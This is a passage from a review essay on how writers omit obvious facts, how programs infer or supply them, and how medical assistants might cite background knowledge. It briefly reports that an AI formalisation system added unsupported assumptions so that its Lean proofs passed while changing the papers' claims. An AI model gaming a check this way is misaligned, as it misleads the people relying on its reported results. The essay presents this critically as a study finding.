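Another approach treats the omission as evidence. Writers tend to mention a citizen's birthplace when readers would assume a different one, as in the example of the Egyptian-born Canadian. To show with invented numbers how this distorts a count, suppose that articles describe 100 citizens of a country.

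| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 90 | 10 |
| Citizens whose birthplace the articles give | 5 | 8 |
| Reporting rate | 5/90 = 5.6% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Reported birthplaces divided by reporting rate | 90 | 10 |

A program that counted only the stated birthplaces would find that 5 of 13 citizens, or 38%, were born in the country. Dividing each count by its reporting rate gives the correct figure of 90%. The rates also show that 85 of the 87 citizens with no stated birthplace were born in the country, so a reader who assumes that any one of them was born there will be right about 98% of the time.

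This correction requires the reporting rates, which the articles don't contain. They show only 5 native-born citizens, 8 born abroad and 87 unknown. The same articles could describe a country where 50 of the 100 citizens were born abroad, if writers gave the birthplace of 10% of the native-born and 16% of the foreign-born. To estimate the rates, someone would have to check a sample of the citizens against another source, such as a register of births. For the cell culture papers, someone could ask a sample of the researchers who gave no temperature what they had used.

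Without such a sample, a program has to assume something about how people write. In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (2011), Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues built Grice's maxim about saying no more than necessary into a statistical model. The model separates what is true from what an article mentions, and connects them with rules such as these:

- Knowledge: fact P ⇒ fact Q
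- Omission: mention P and fact Q ⇒ no mention of Q
- Exception: mention P(x, y) and fact Q(x, z), where y ≠ z ⇒ mention Q(x, z)

If P is birthplace and Q is citizenship, the knowledge rule is that people are citizens of the country where they were born. Under the omission rule, an article that gives a person's birthplace will leave out a matching citizenship. Under the exception rule, an article about a Canadian born in Egypt will mention both countries, because readers would otherwise assume the person was Egyptian.

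All of these rules have exceptions, so each has a weight *w*. The probability of any combination of facts and mentions is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights *w* of all the rules it satisfies)

A combination of facts that breaks a rule with a large weight is therefore unlikely but not impossible. To learn the weights, the program estimates the missing facts using its current weights, adjusts the weights to fit the articles better, and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

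Sorower and colleagues compared this model with one that assumes writers omit facts at random. For football, the table shows the share of games each model completed correctly, counting only games that the correct rules could complete. For the other subjects, it shows the probability each model gave to the missing fact that the researchers counted as correct.

| Missing fact | Model based on Grice | Random omission |
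|---|---|---|
| Football: winner, loser, home team or away team | 100% | 50% |
| Person's citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Person's birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Country of a hijacked ship's owner | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Country whose flag the ship flew | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The football reports fit the assumption that writers leave out facts readers can infer. In 54 of the 55 test games, the story named either the winner or the loser but not both, which would happen in at most half of the games if writers chose at random. The ship stories fit too, since the countries differed in 14 of the 16 stories that gave both. But only six articles gave both a person's birthplace and citizenship, and in four of those they were the same, so the writers had included a fact that readers could have guessed.

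A probability of 1.000 is also too confident. In the invented example, about 2% of the citizens with no stated birthplace were born abroad. Ships often fly a foreign flag, and a reporter who gives only the flag may not know who owns the ship. Sorower and colleagues do not describe checking the missing countries against shipping records.

The program can also learn a false rule that still helps it guess. The researchers generated artificial football stories, none of which gave all the facts of a game. From these, the program learned to fill in the missing facts for 41% of similar games, partly by using a rule that the home team always wins.

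### Rules from frequent to rare relations

Raghavan and Mooney (2013), in *Online Inference-Rule Learning from Natural-Language Extractions*, assumed that frequently stated relations tend to imply rarely stated ones. For instance, an article may say that someone captains Real Madrid without adding that the person is a member of the team.

Their program used facts that other software had extracted from 10,000 news articles about terrorism, an average of 93 per article. In each article, it linked pairs of facts that shared a name, with an arrow from the more frequent relation to the less frequent one. In their example, an article on Barack Obama states who leads a country (a relation with 30 occurrences so far), where a person was born (23) and a person's citizenship (20). From these, the program creates the rules that a country's leader was born there, that a country's leader is a citizen,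 and that a person born in a country is a citizen. The program then replaced the names with variables and kept the rules that recurred most often.

The direction of a learned rule depends on how often each fact is mentioned. In the articles that Sorower and colleagues used, citizenship appeared 583 times and birthplace 25 times, so the same program would have learned that a country's citizens were born there. That rule is usually right, but it is wrong about naturalised citizens. The reverse rule, that people are citizens of the country where they were born, is also usually right, except for people who never became citizens of that country.

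Raghavan and Mooney decided how much to trust each rule by using the dictionary database WordNet to measure how close in meaning its words were. The rule that a leader was born in the country got a weight of 0.62, and the rule that a leader is a citizen got 0.48. The citizenship rule should have the higher weight, because some leaders were born abroad but nearly all are citizens. Two relations can have similar words because they concern the same subject, even if one doesn't follow from the other.

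Even so, these weights worked better overall than weighting every rule equally. The researchers combined their rules with those of an older program and checked the inferences by hand for 40 articles. At an average of one inference per article, 80.6% were correct. They then removed four of the 14 relations, including which school a person attended, because the programs had learned inaccurate rules for some of them. Accuracy was 90% on the remaining relations, which are easier to infer.

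### Unstated premises in research papers

These studies were not designed for research papers. PaperRepro, by Li and colleagues, does infer missing details from neighbouring papers, but mainly by finding habits in their code. *Implementing Argumentation Schemes as Logic Programs*, by Nancy Green, deals with the text of biomedical articles. Its seven rules can recognise an argument even if its conclusion is implicit, but other software must first extract the relations in the text.

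Language models can propose missing premises without hand-written rules. *GAPMAP* (Salem and White, 2025) found that models were good at identifying gaps in biomedical knowledge, including ones that authors only imply. But these gaps are things a field does not yet know, rather than things it takes for granted.

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) studies everyday arguments with missing premises. For example, a forecast of rain does not by itself imply that you should take an umbrella. That conclusion follows once someone adds the premise that you should take an umbrella if rain is forecast. The paper's system uses a language model to supply the missing premises, translates the whole argument into logic, and checks with a solver whether the conclusion follows.

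*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), also by Feng and Hunter, applied the approach to 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. The system had to decide whether one statement supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. It was right 42.6% of the time without added premises and 55.5% with four added steps, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But the language model that wrote the premises was given the information that the statements supported or contradicted each other, and asked to explain why. The improvement shows that the premises helped the solver, but it doesn't show that the model could have judged the arguments itself.

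A premise may also complete an argument without being what the author meant. One text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. The model added one premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for more steps, it claimed that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases. The author may only have meant that landfills are unpleasant to live near. In the earlier study, the same model also had to write reasoning from each premise to a neutral or opposite conclusion, to provide wrong options for the test. If a model can write reasoning from the same premise to different conclusions, a plausible link is weak evidence of what an author assumed.

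### Assumptions that a proof needs

Mathematics offers a stricter check, because the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. Ordinary proofs skip steps and leave out conditions, such as a set being non-empty. *AIProver* (2026) points out that a model translating a theorem into formal language has to recover these conditions and may guess wrong without any sign of the error.

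*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system in which language models review each statement in a paper, record the most plausible reading where the text leaves it open, and refer points they can't settle to the paper's authors. The models then write the proofs in Lean. The developers tried the system on one of their own papers, about the effects of treatments in extreme events. It recorded 94 unstated readings, such as that an inequality applies to both treatments. The authors had to settle four more points, including whether a particular constant could change with the sample size.

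The review also found that five of the paper's seven results did not hold as printed. One was a formula for the effect of a treatment, which the authors had stated under two conditions. The proof needed a third, roughly that among people with the same background and the same random influences, those who get the treatment would have had the same outcomes without it as those who don't. A model constructed a case that met both stated conditions, in which the formula gave 3/2 and the true effect was 3/4. A colleague would probably supply most of the 94 readings without noticing, but even the authors had missed this condition.

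A system that can't consult a paper's authors has to choose which assumptions to add. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, and every proof passed. Experts then compared the formal statements with the papers. They accepted an added assumption if the rest of the paper supported it, but counted it as an error if it narrowed the paper's claim without such support. They judged 473 of the 494 items faithful (95.7%).

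The other 21 had also passed Lean, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the paper. When the system repeatedly failed to prove a result, it could add assumptions, which can make a proof succeed by changing the claim. In one example, it assumed key facts that the proof should have derived. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, the worst of which had 6 unfaithful items out of 24. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a way to make such additions visible by labelling every condition that appears in the formal statement but not in the paper.

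Writing a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, can expose an assumption that the original paper doesn't hint at, because the proof fails without it. Most papers outside mathematics can't be checked this way. A biologist's conclusion may depend on the cells having been kept at 37°C, but the argument will still look complete to a reader who doesn't think about temperature.

Looking for sentences that hint at unstated facts doesn't help with the most basic ones, such as that nothing can be in two places at once, because people hardly ever allude to them. Gordon and Van Durme thought that, at worst, reporting bias might set an upper limit on how much human knowledge programs can learn from text.

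## Which other sources can supply the missing facts?

Some facts never appear in research papers, so AI systems that need them must get them from other sources. Databases, textbooks and books for small children contain many of these facts, pictures show others, and experts know some that they haven't published. These sources differ in what they cover, how facts get into them, how people find errors in them, and how much adding them to AI systems has helped.

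### Common-sense databases

Cyc, the knowledge base that once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, is one of the oldest attempts to record common-sense knowledge. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, and staff wrote most of it by hand in a logical language. One rule states that every chordate (the group that includes all animals with backbones) has a mother. By 2002 the project had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. It grew from about a million rules and facts in 1994 to 24.5 million in 2017.

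Cyc keeps its contents in sections, each of which must be free of contradictions. This rule helps staff find entries that conflict with others in the same section. It can miss a false entry that conflicts with nothing, and it doesn't reveal gaps, such as missing entries for obscure people of the nineteenth century.

In 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn questions about heart and chest surgery into queries a database could answer. This shows that Cyc can work in a specialist field, but not how much its common-sense rules contributed.

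Volunteers can supply common-sense facts for less money than paid staff. Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, collected over a million English facts from more than 15,000 people between 1999 and 2016. Contributors first typed whole sentences and later filled in the blanks of templates. Filling in a blank gives people a reason to state obvious facts that they wouldn't mention in conversation. The entries include the fact that the sun is very hot, but also the claim that washing the dishes is the last thing you do when you cook dinner, which many cooks would dispute.

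*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a knowledge graph that grew out of this project and also draws on dictionaries, part of Cyc and word games designed to collect common knowledge. It has over 21 million links, but 18.1 million of them come from the dictionary Wiktionary and mostly supply vocabulary in many languages. Facts such as "a wheel is part of a car" come mainly from the volunteers and the games, so ConceptNet contains far less common sense than the total suggests.

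Its entries represent words rather than the things they name, so "lead" has one main entry for both the metal and a dog's leash. This makes it better suited to everyday language than to toxicology.

Speer and colleagues tested whether ConceptNet adds anything to what a program learns from text. They combined it with word embeddings, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it. The combination answered 56.1% of a set of SAT-style analogy questions correctly, slightly below the average test-taker and equal to the best earlier system. In 2016, then, ConceptNet held information that the embeddings had missed. Language models have since far surpassed those embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about whether ConceptNet would help a current system.

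### Scientific ontologies

An ontology is a database that defines the things in a field and the relations between them. Specialists at the University of Washington built the Foundational Model of Anatomy, which has an entry for the spleen and its parts. They worked through the body systematically, so they included the spleen as well as the eye, regardless of how often people write about each. The ontology describes a standard body, so an AI system can't learn from it how many people have lost their spleens.

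The Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do, shows how experts can add facts that papers leave out. Its curators read papers and label each entry with a code for the type of evidence behind it. One code marks facts that the curator inferred. For example, if a paper shows that a human protein switches genes on, a curator can record that the protein works in the cell nucleus, where the genes are. Because these entries are marked, other curators can find and check them later.

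Ontologies cover kinds, parts and names far better than they cover practice. An anatomist can make a complete list of the body's organs, but no such list exists for everything a chemist does without thinking. Most ontologies would therefore supply the missing fact about spleens but not the one about the incubator's temperature.

### Textbooks and reference works

Textbooks state settled facts plainly, as Latour and Woolgar noticed, and they are compact. *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering* (2023) used 51 medical textbooks with fewer than 350,000 paragraphs in total, while Wikipedia has millions. Authors and editors correct a textbook between editions, but anyone can immediately correct or damage Wikipedia.

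In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared PubMed abstracts, 18 textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls (a collection of short reviews for doctors at work) by giving a language model passages from each. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given 32 passages. The first three columns are medical exams, and the last two are questions about research findings.

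| Source of the passages | MMLU-Med | MedQA-US | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 74.3 |
| PubMed | 73.4 | 64.7 | 54.8 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| StatPearls | 73.8 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| Textbooks | 75.8 | 66.1 | 55.6 | 30.4 | 60.7 |
| Wikipedia | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 31.0 | 72.0 |
| All four | 75.5 | 66.6 | 58.0 | 67.4 | 90.3 |

Exam questions come closest to testing what a field expects its members to know, and textbooks helped with them only slightly. The largest gain was 2.9 points, on an exam where each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Textbooks lowered scores on the research questions, possibly because the passages didn't mention the finding and the model therefore answered "no" or "maybe". PubMed helped with these questions because they were written from PubMed papers.

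GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, could already answer most of the exam questions. With passages from all four sources, its exam scores fell by 1 to 3 points, while its score on PubMedQA rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Looking up background facts can therefore lower a model's scores if it has already learned them and the passages distract it. This probably applies even more to today's models, though a textbook may still be useful to cite.

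*To Generate or to Retrieve?* (2024) likewise reports that textbooks did only marginally better than the medical part of Wikipedia.

None of these experiments tested clinical guidelines separately. Guidelines tell doctors what to do for a given condition. Panels of specialists usually write them after reviewing the trials, and they include routine steps that a trial report would leave out. But guidelines are also written for doctors, so the panels have no more reason than researchers to state basic facts, such as that patients have spleens.

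Designers now tend to combine sources. *Biomedical Question Answering via Multi-Level Summarization on a Local Knowledge Graph* (2025) uses Simple Wikipedia for general knowledge, textbooks for foundations, StatPearls for medical detail and PubMed for findings. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses only two sources, textbooks for definitions and established principles, and StatPearls for clinical practice.

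### Wikipedia and PubMed as evidence for claims

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) tested which source works better for checking claims. They varied only the source and the search method. For each claim, their program fetched ten documents, picked the ten most relevant sentences and judged whether these supported or refuted the claim.

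Two of their four sets of claims came from biomedical papers (SciFact and PubMedQA). HealthFC contains health questions from the public, such as whether coffee increases the risk of heart disease, and CoVert contains medical claims from Twitter. The table gives F1 scores for the "supported" verdict, using a search that matches meaning. The last column gives the score for answering "supported" every time, calculated from the number of true and false claims in each set.

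| Claims | Evidence chosen by the dataset's makers | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google snippets | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 82.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA | 77.3 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| CoVert | 83.4 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 85.7 |

PubMed did slightly better on the specialist claims, and Wikipedia did clearly better on the public's claims. Google's high scores on the first two sets are an artefact, because it could find the exact sentences the claims came from.

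The last column shows how weak the program was. When most claims are true, a program can get a high F1 by saying "supported", and always saying so would have matched or beaten the program's score with either source on every set. The published figures also imply that on HealthFC about 65% of its verdicts were right with Wikipedia and 59% with PubMed, while on SciFact about 64% were right with Wikipedia and 68% with PubMed. The order of the two sources holds up, but a program that judged evidence better might change the size of the gap.

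For example, when asked whether taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds, the program found a sentence on PubMed about how vitamin C affects the length of colds, and wrongly answered "supported". Wikipedia's article reported the conclusion of a systematic review (a study that pools the available trials) that vitamin C does not prevent colds. Wikipedia encourages editors to cite such reviews, and the passages retrieved for the 327 HealthFC claims mentioned "systematic review" 89 times.

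Wikipedia failed when a claim was too specific. For the false claim that macrolides, a class of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks, the program found only a chemical definition of macrolides and labeled the claim "supported". PubMed had a study reporting a higher risk of heart attacks with macrolides.

Vladika and Matthes left out every claim labelled as having too little evidence, so they did not test what happens when neither source mentions a fact. Their question is still open, so a later benchmark, *MRAG* (2026), again compares a medical collection with Wikipedia, a mixture of the two, and the whole web.

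### Books for small children

A book for a two-year-old may state that fire is hot, which newspaper writers have no reason to do. English Wikipedia mentions "cold" fires 238 times and "hot" fires 173 times. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) tested how much more common sense children's books contain than other text. The researchers took 4,245 basic properties that people had listed for 638 things, such as that alligators are green, and counted how often four collections of text stated them.

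| Collection | Statements per 1,000 sentences | Statements per 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| C4, a sample of general web pages | 10.0 | 49 |
| Novels for readers of about 12 to 14 | 10.3 | 49 |
| The most readable 11% of C4 | 11.0 | 77 |
| InfantBooks, 496 books for ages 1 to 6 | 30.7 | 256 |

The books for the youngest children stated common-sense facts five times as often per word as ordinary web pages, while novels for older children stated them hardly more often than web pages did. By about age 12, readers presumably know enough that authors stop stating such facts.

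However, InfantBooks has only about 2 megabytes of text, compared with 305 gigabytes in C4. At these rates, the 496 books contain roughly 800 such statements and C4 contains tens of millions. Web text is therefore the better source if the goal is only to find each fact once, but the picture books give a better idea of which facts are basic.

The researchers therefore used InfantBooks to further train an existing language model, BERT. Before this training, BERT completed "Bears ___" with words such as "Club" and "Town". Afterwards it completed it with "bite", "eat" and "walk". Its top prediction for the properties that people had listed was right 10.6% of the time, up from 9.1%, and its accuracy on another set of common-sense sentences rose from 32.7% to 37.4%. On ConceptNet's sentences, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 17.7%. The books made almost no difference to a model that had also trained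 on ConceptNet.

These gains are small, and BERT dates from 2018. Much larger models have probably already been trained on plenty of children's stories. The density figures don't depend on the model, and they are the clearest sign that reporting bias shrinks when writers assume their readers know less.

### Facts written by language models

A language model can write common-sense facts far faster than volunteers. For COMET, researchers trained an early GPT model on ConceptNet entries to complete new ones. A user could enter "car" and "used for" and get suggestions. For ATOMIC-10x, GPT-3 wrote about 6.5 million statements on everyday events, and a second model, trained on human judgements, filtered out doubtful ones.

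The objection to using these models is that they learned from text with the same gaps. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* argues that what they generate still depends on how often things appear in their training text. The facts are usually present but poorly ordered. Ascent, a database extracted from web pages, has 2,800 statements about elephants, and the hard part is putting the basic ones first.

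The strength of the objection depends on how people use the model. The experiments with PaLM showed that a large model answers correctly when asked directly what colour most bananas are. When asked to list facts about bananas, the model has to choose which ones to include, and writers' habits have more influence on the answer. Someone who wants the obvious facts has to ask about them one by one, and so must already know which to ask about.

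Generated facts can still help a weaker model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, had GPT-5.1 write collections of factual statements for four medical tests. Smaller models consulted these collections whenever a detector flagged a reasoning step as possibly wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved from 57.0% to 81.7% on MedMCQA and from 50.3% to 58.8% on a set of difficult cases from a medical journal.

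That is a much larger gain than Xiong and colleagues got from textbooks, but the researchers prepared each collection for a particular test. They took steps to keep the answers out, but the statements still covered the subjects being tested. A system reading a new paper has no such collection, because nobody knows in advance which omitted fact it will need. GPT-5.1 would also learn little from statements it had written.

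### Social bias in common-sense databases

People who contribute "common sense" to databases sometimes contribute their prejudices too. Gruet (2022), in *‘That’s Just Common Sense’*, a University of Southern California article, reported that up to 38.6% of the "facts" in two such databases were biased. The figure comes from *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and applies to a much smaller set of statements than the headline suggests.

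Mehrabi and colleagues listed 329 words for groups of people, by origin, religion, gender and profession. They then collected over 100,000 statements about these groups from ConceptNet and about 30,000 from GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences taken mostly from the web. They hid the group's name in each statement so that it could not influence the result, then used one program to rate the statement's sentiment and another to rate its "regard", meaning how well or badly it presented the group.

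They counted every statement that was not neutral, whether it was flattering or hostile.

| Database | Not neutral by sentiment | Not neutral by regard |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% |

So one program rated 38.6% of GenericsKB's roughly 11,000 statements about these groups as positive or negative. The whole collection has over a million statements, most of them about other things. A harmless sentence such as "firefighters save lives" would probably count towards the 38.6%.

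The programs also made many mistakes. People who labelled a sample of the GenericsKB statements agreed with the regard program on 60.9% of them. Of the statements it had marked as prejudiced, people agreed on only a third. The labellers often disagreed with each other, so no exact figure is possible.

Some entries are clearly biased. ConceptNet linked "lawyer" to "dishonest", and GenericsKB included the claim that lawyers are a menace to society. COMET, a model trained on ConceptNet, produced the claims that Muslims cause terrorism and Mexicans cause poverty. COMET seems to have made the bias worse. The regard program rated at most 17% of ConceptNet's statements about any one group as negative, while the average for religious groups in COMET's output was about 25%.

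Removing the suspect entries can make a model's output less valid. Mehrabi and colleagues deleted every non-neutral statement from ConceptNet and retrained COMET. People then rated 60.5% of its output as neutral, up from 55.8%, but only 49.9% as valid, down from 55.8%. The filter had presumably removed many true statements along with the prejudiced ones. This matters in medicine, where such a filter might also classify a true statement about a group's high risk of some disease as negative.

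### Pictures and film

Photographs show facts that captions rarely mention, such as that taps are above the sink. This is why Paik and colleagues got better colour predictions from a model trained on pictures as well as text. But models usually learn what a picture shows from its caption, so they can miss what the caption leaves out, as Kamath and colleagues found.

Pictures also have a reporting bias. People photograph weddings more often than washing-up, and spleens appear mainly in scans and photographs of operations, where something may be wrong with them. To estimate the normal size of a spleen from published scans, you would need to know why each patient was scanned.

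Film adds the order of events and hand movements, which makes it promising for laboratory methods. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* publishes filmed procedures along with written ones. A film of a working TEA laser would have shown how close the capacitor was to the electrode. But a viewer might still not realise that the distance mattered, and film doesn't show humidity or the quality of a vacuum unless a gauge is in view.

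### Asking experts, or watching them

Some facts come out only in conversation. Chemists told Sun and David, for example, that certain compounds are easier to make in winter. But interviews are slow, and experts can't always explain what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried having a language model describe experts' know-how from examples of their work (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*).

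The experts were maths tutors. An earlier team had collected 700 short conversations in which a child makes a mistake, along with a novice's reply and an expert's. That team had also interviewed four experts and written up their reasoning as a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write down the steps that expert teachers follow. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations.

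They then gave each guide to different groups of novices, 456 people in all, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell short of the experts'.

| Guide given to the novices | Average shortfall in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
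| Written by GPT-4o from conversations | −0.09 |

Novices who used the guide based on conversations scored about as well as the experts. The guide based on interviews was no better than the one GPT-4o wrote from its training alone, which suggests that either the experts had left out much of what they knew or the model had already learned what they said.

Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies were. The guide based on conversations did not make replies significantly more useful than the one based on interviews. The conversation-based guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job". Experts may do this without thinking of it as part of their reasoning, so it is a simple example of unstated knowledge. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from a college's tutoring website worked about as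 well overall, though those replies were less useful.

A model scored the replies, but eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of them in a similar order (correlation 0.71 overall, 0.54 for usefulness). The method also needs a capable model. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku did the whole task, its guides didn't improve the replies.

For research papers, the equivalent of the conversations would be records of what scientists do, such as laboratory notebooks, instrument logs and code. PaperRepro already does something similar when it looks for habits shared by many programs. Notebooks would be harder to use because few scientists publish them, and they too contain only what their authors thought worth writing down.

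### Everyday facts and field background knowledge

The best sources for everyday facts are rarely the best for specialist facts. The table compares sources on three facts discussed earlier: that people have spleens, that biologists usually grow mammalian cells at 37°C, and that chemists add extra bismuth when they make bismuth ferrite films. The entries are judgements based on how each source gets its facts, not test results.

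| Source | Spleens | 37°C | Extra bismuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc and ConceptNet | Probably | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Anatomy ontology | Yes | No | No |
| Textbooks and laboratory manuals | Yes | Yes | Only specialised ones |
| Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Books for small children | Rarely | No | No |
| Statements from a large language model | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Pictures and film | In scans and operations | If a display is in view | Unlikely |
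| Specialists | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coverage gets worse as the group that shares the knowledge gets smaller. Thousands of students need to learn how to grow cells, so someone writes a manual. Perhaps only a few hundred laboratories make bismuth ferrite films, so a newcomer learns about the bismuth from a colleague or a failed attempt. Textbooks also take years to reflect changes in practice, so a field's newest habits may not appear in any written source.

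For a specialty of that size, the best written source may be the field's older papers, published when the practice was new enough to need explaining. Otherwise someone has to ask the people who make the films. That would be less work than finding out by experiment, as Cruse and colleagues' chemists did.

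## How can a system use facts it cannot cite and stay checkable?

A system that has found a missing fact, in a textbook or in model memory, still has to decide whether to use it in an answer when no paper supports it. Suppose a rugby player who had her spleen removed years ago catches glandular fever. The infection can enlarge the spleen and occasionally make it rupture, so doctors advise patients to avoid contact sport for several weeks. She asks a medical assistant that answers from research papers whether she has to stop playing to protect her spleen. She doesn't, because she no longer has one, but researchers who write about glandular fever usually assume that their patients have spleens.

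If the assistant may use only what papers state, it could tell her to rest for several weeks and link to a sound paper. Anyone who followed the link would find that advice, but it doesn't apply to her. If the assistant may use model memory freely, it will probably give the right answer, but she would see no source for it. A false statement from memory would look the same.

### The case for each rule

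The strict rule requires a system to support every statement with a passage it has retrieved, and to decline to answer if the passages don't answer the question. A doctor can then check the answer by reading the passages instead of trusting the model.

Such caution is justified in medicine, where models get even simple facts wrong. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with statements built from UMLS, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. It made three false versions of each true statement by swapping in another item of the same type. GPT-4o mini labelled as true the claim that a multivitamin tablet contained Lipitor, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The three GPT models tested were right on 83% of the statements on average, while rejecting every statement would have scored 75%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably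 make fewer such errors, but users still have no way to spot them.

The argument for using memory is that doctors need background facts too. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had experts evaluate medical answers and found that essential information was missing more often when the system had not retrieved or cited evidence for it. This was true even when the same model had included the information in an answer written without any documents.

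A model that defers to its documents can also accept absurd ones. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, and the trial reports that answer them. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same, or answer "uncertain".

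Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the trials had reported for the real treatment. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 points higher for the altered trials than for the real ones. The questions began with "Given these studies", so a model that reported what the altered trials found was arguably doing as asked. The models failed by so rarely adding a warning. A doctor would object at once, using background knowledge that no trial report contains.

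### Deciding which statements need a citation

One way to relax the strict rule is to require sources only for statements that need them, as Wikipedia editors do. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) lists the editors' reasons for citing or not citing, based on the site's rules in three languages and explanations from 36 editors. The eight reasons to cite include statistics, quotations, scientific claims and surprising claims. Common knowledge is one of the five reasons not to cite.

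Scientists also cite selectively. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *CiteWorth*, collected 1.18 million sentences from papers in ten fields and found that 32% carried a citation. Many of the other 68% report the authors' own methods and results rather than common knowledge. The best program for identifying sentences with citations reached an F1 score of 67%, or 62% without the surrounding paragraph.

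Fact-checkers similarly have to decide whether a claim is worth checking, a property researchers call check-worthiness. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of claims in real chatbot conversations, gives "Cows drink water" as an example of a claim that isn't.

For the rugby player, an assistant that worked this way might write: "Glandular fever can make the spleen rupture [link]. You have no spleen, so this risk doesn't apply to you." The experimental prompt in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) has a similar effect, because it tells the model to cite a document if it is relevant and otherwise answer from its own knowledge without a citation. The player can't tell whether the answer's second sentence lacks a link because the fact is obvious or because the assistant looked for a source and found none.

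Models also predict poorly where people want sources. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people choose which of two Wikipedia sentences should get a citation. People chose medical sentences over those from every other category, in 57% to 76% of comparisons. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched people's choices in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people.

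The larger risk is a false claim that sounds like common knowledge. In *MultiCW* (2026), a benchmark for check-worthiness, one prompt has the model judge whether a claim is common knowledge and agrees with widely accepted facts. If so, the claim isn't checked, which means the model has to decide that it is true before anyone has looked for evidence. *MedFact* (2025) instead judges claims in chatbots' medical answers by how widely people discuss them and by their public interest, impact and timeliness. A wrong dose that nobody has debated would score low on most of these criteria, even if it were dangerous.

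### Searching reference works

When papers don't state a background fact, a system can cite a textbook or other reference work. The player might then see two links, one to a paper on glandular fever and one to a surgery textbook. The textbook could also improve the answer, because some people have a small extra spleen that can remain after the operation. Her risk is therefore very low but not zero, which an assistant relying only on the obvious fact would have missed.

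Li and colleagues also tested their medical statements with retrieval. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85% to 96.5%, mostly because it accepted 99% of the true statements, up from 64%. But the researchers had built the searchable collection from the same UMLS facts as the test, so the system could usually find each true statement almost word for word. This shows that a capable model will use a background fact once it retrieves a sentence stating it. Xiong and colleagues found much smaller gains on medical exams when the system retrieved from real textbooks.

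Accuracy for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 56% to 34.5% because it accepted nearly every statement, true or false, when given documents. Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval also reduced uncertainty, but they report only accuracy for this experiment.

### Answering from memory with a label

When no reference work helps, a system can use model memory and mark it as such. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. The model reviews the retrieved documents and its own knowledge of the question, then writes a list of references before its answer. Each reference is either an exact extract from a document or a passage the model writes from memory, with a confidence score.

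To teach a model realistic scores, the researchers had it write several passages from memory on each question and checked how many contained the right answer. If seven out of ten did, the target score was 70%. They then tested the scores by sorting the memory passages into groups with similar scores and calculating the expected calibration error:

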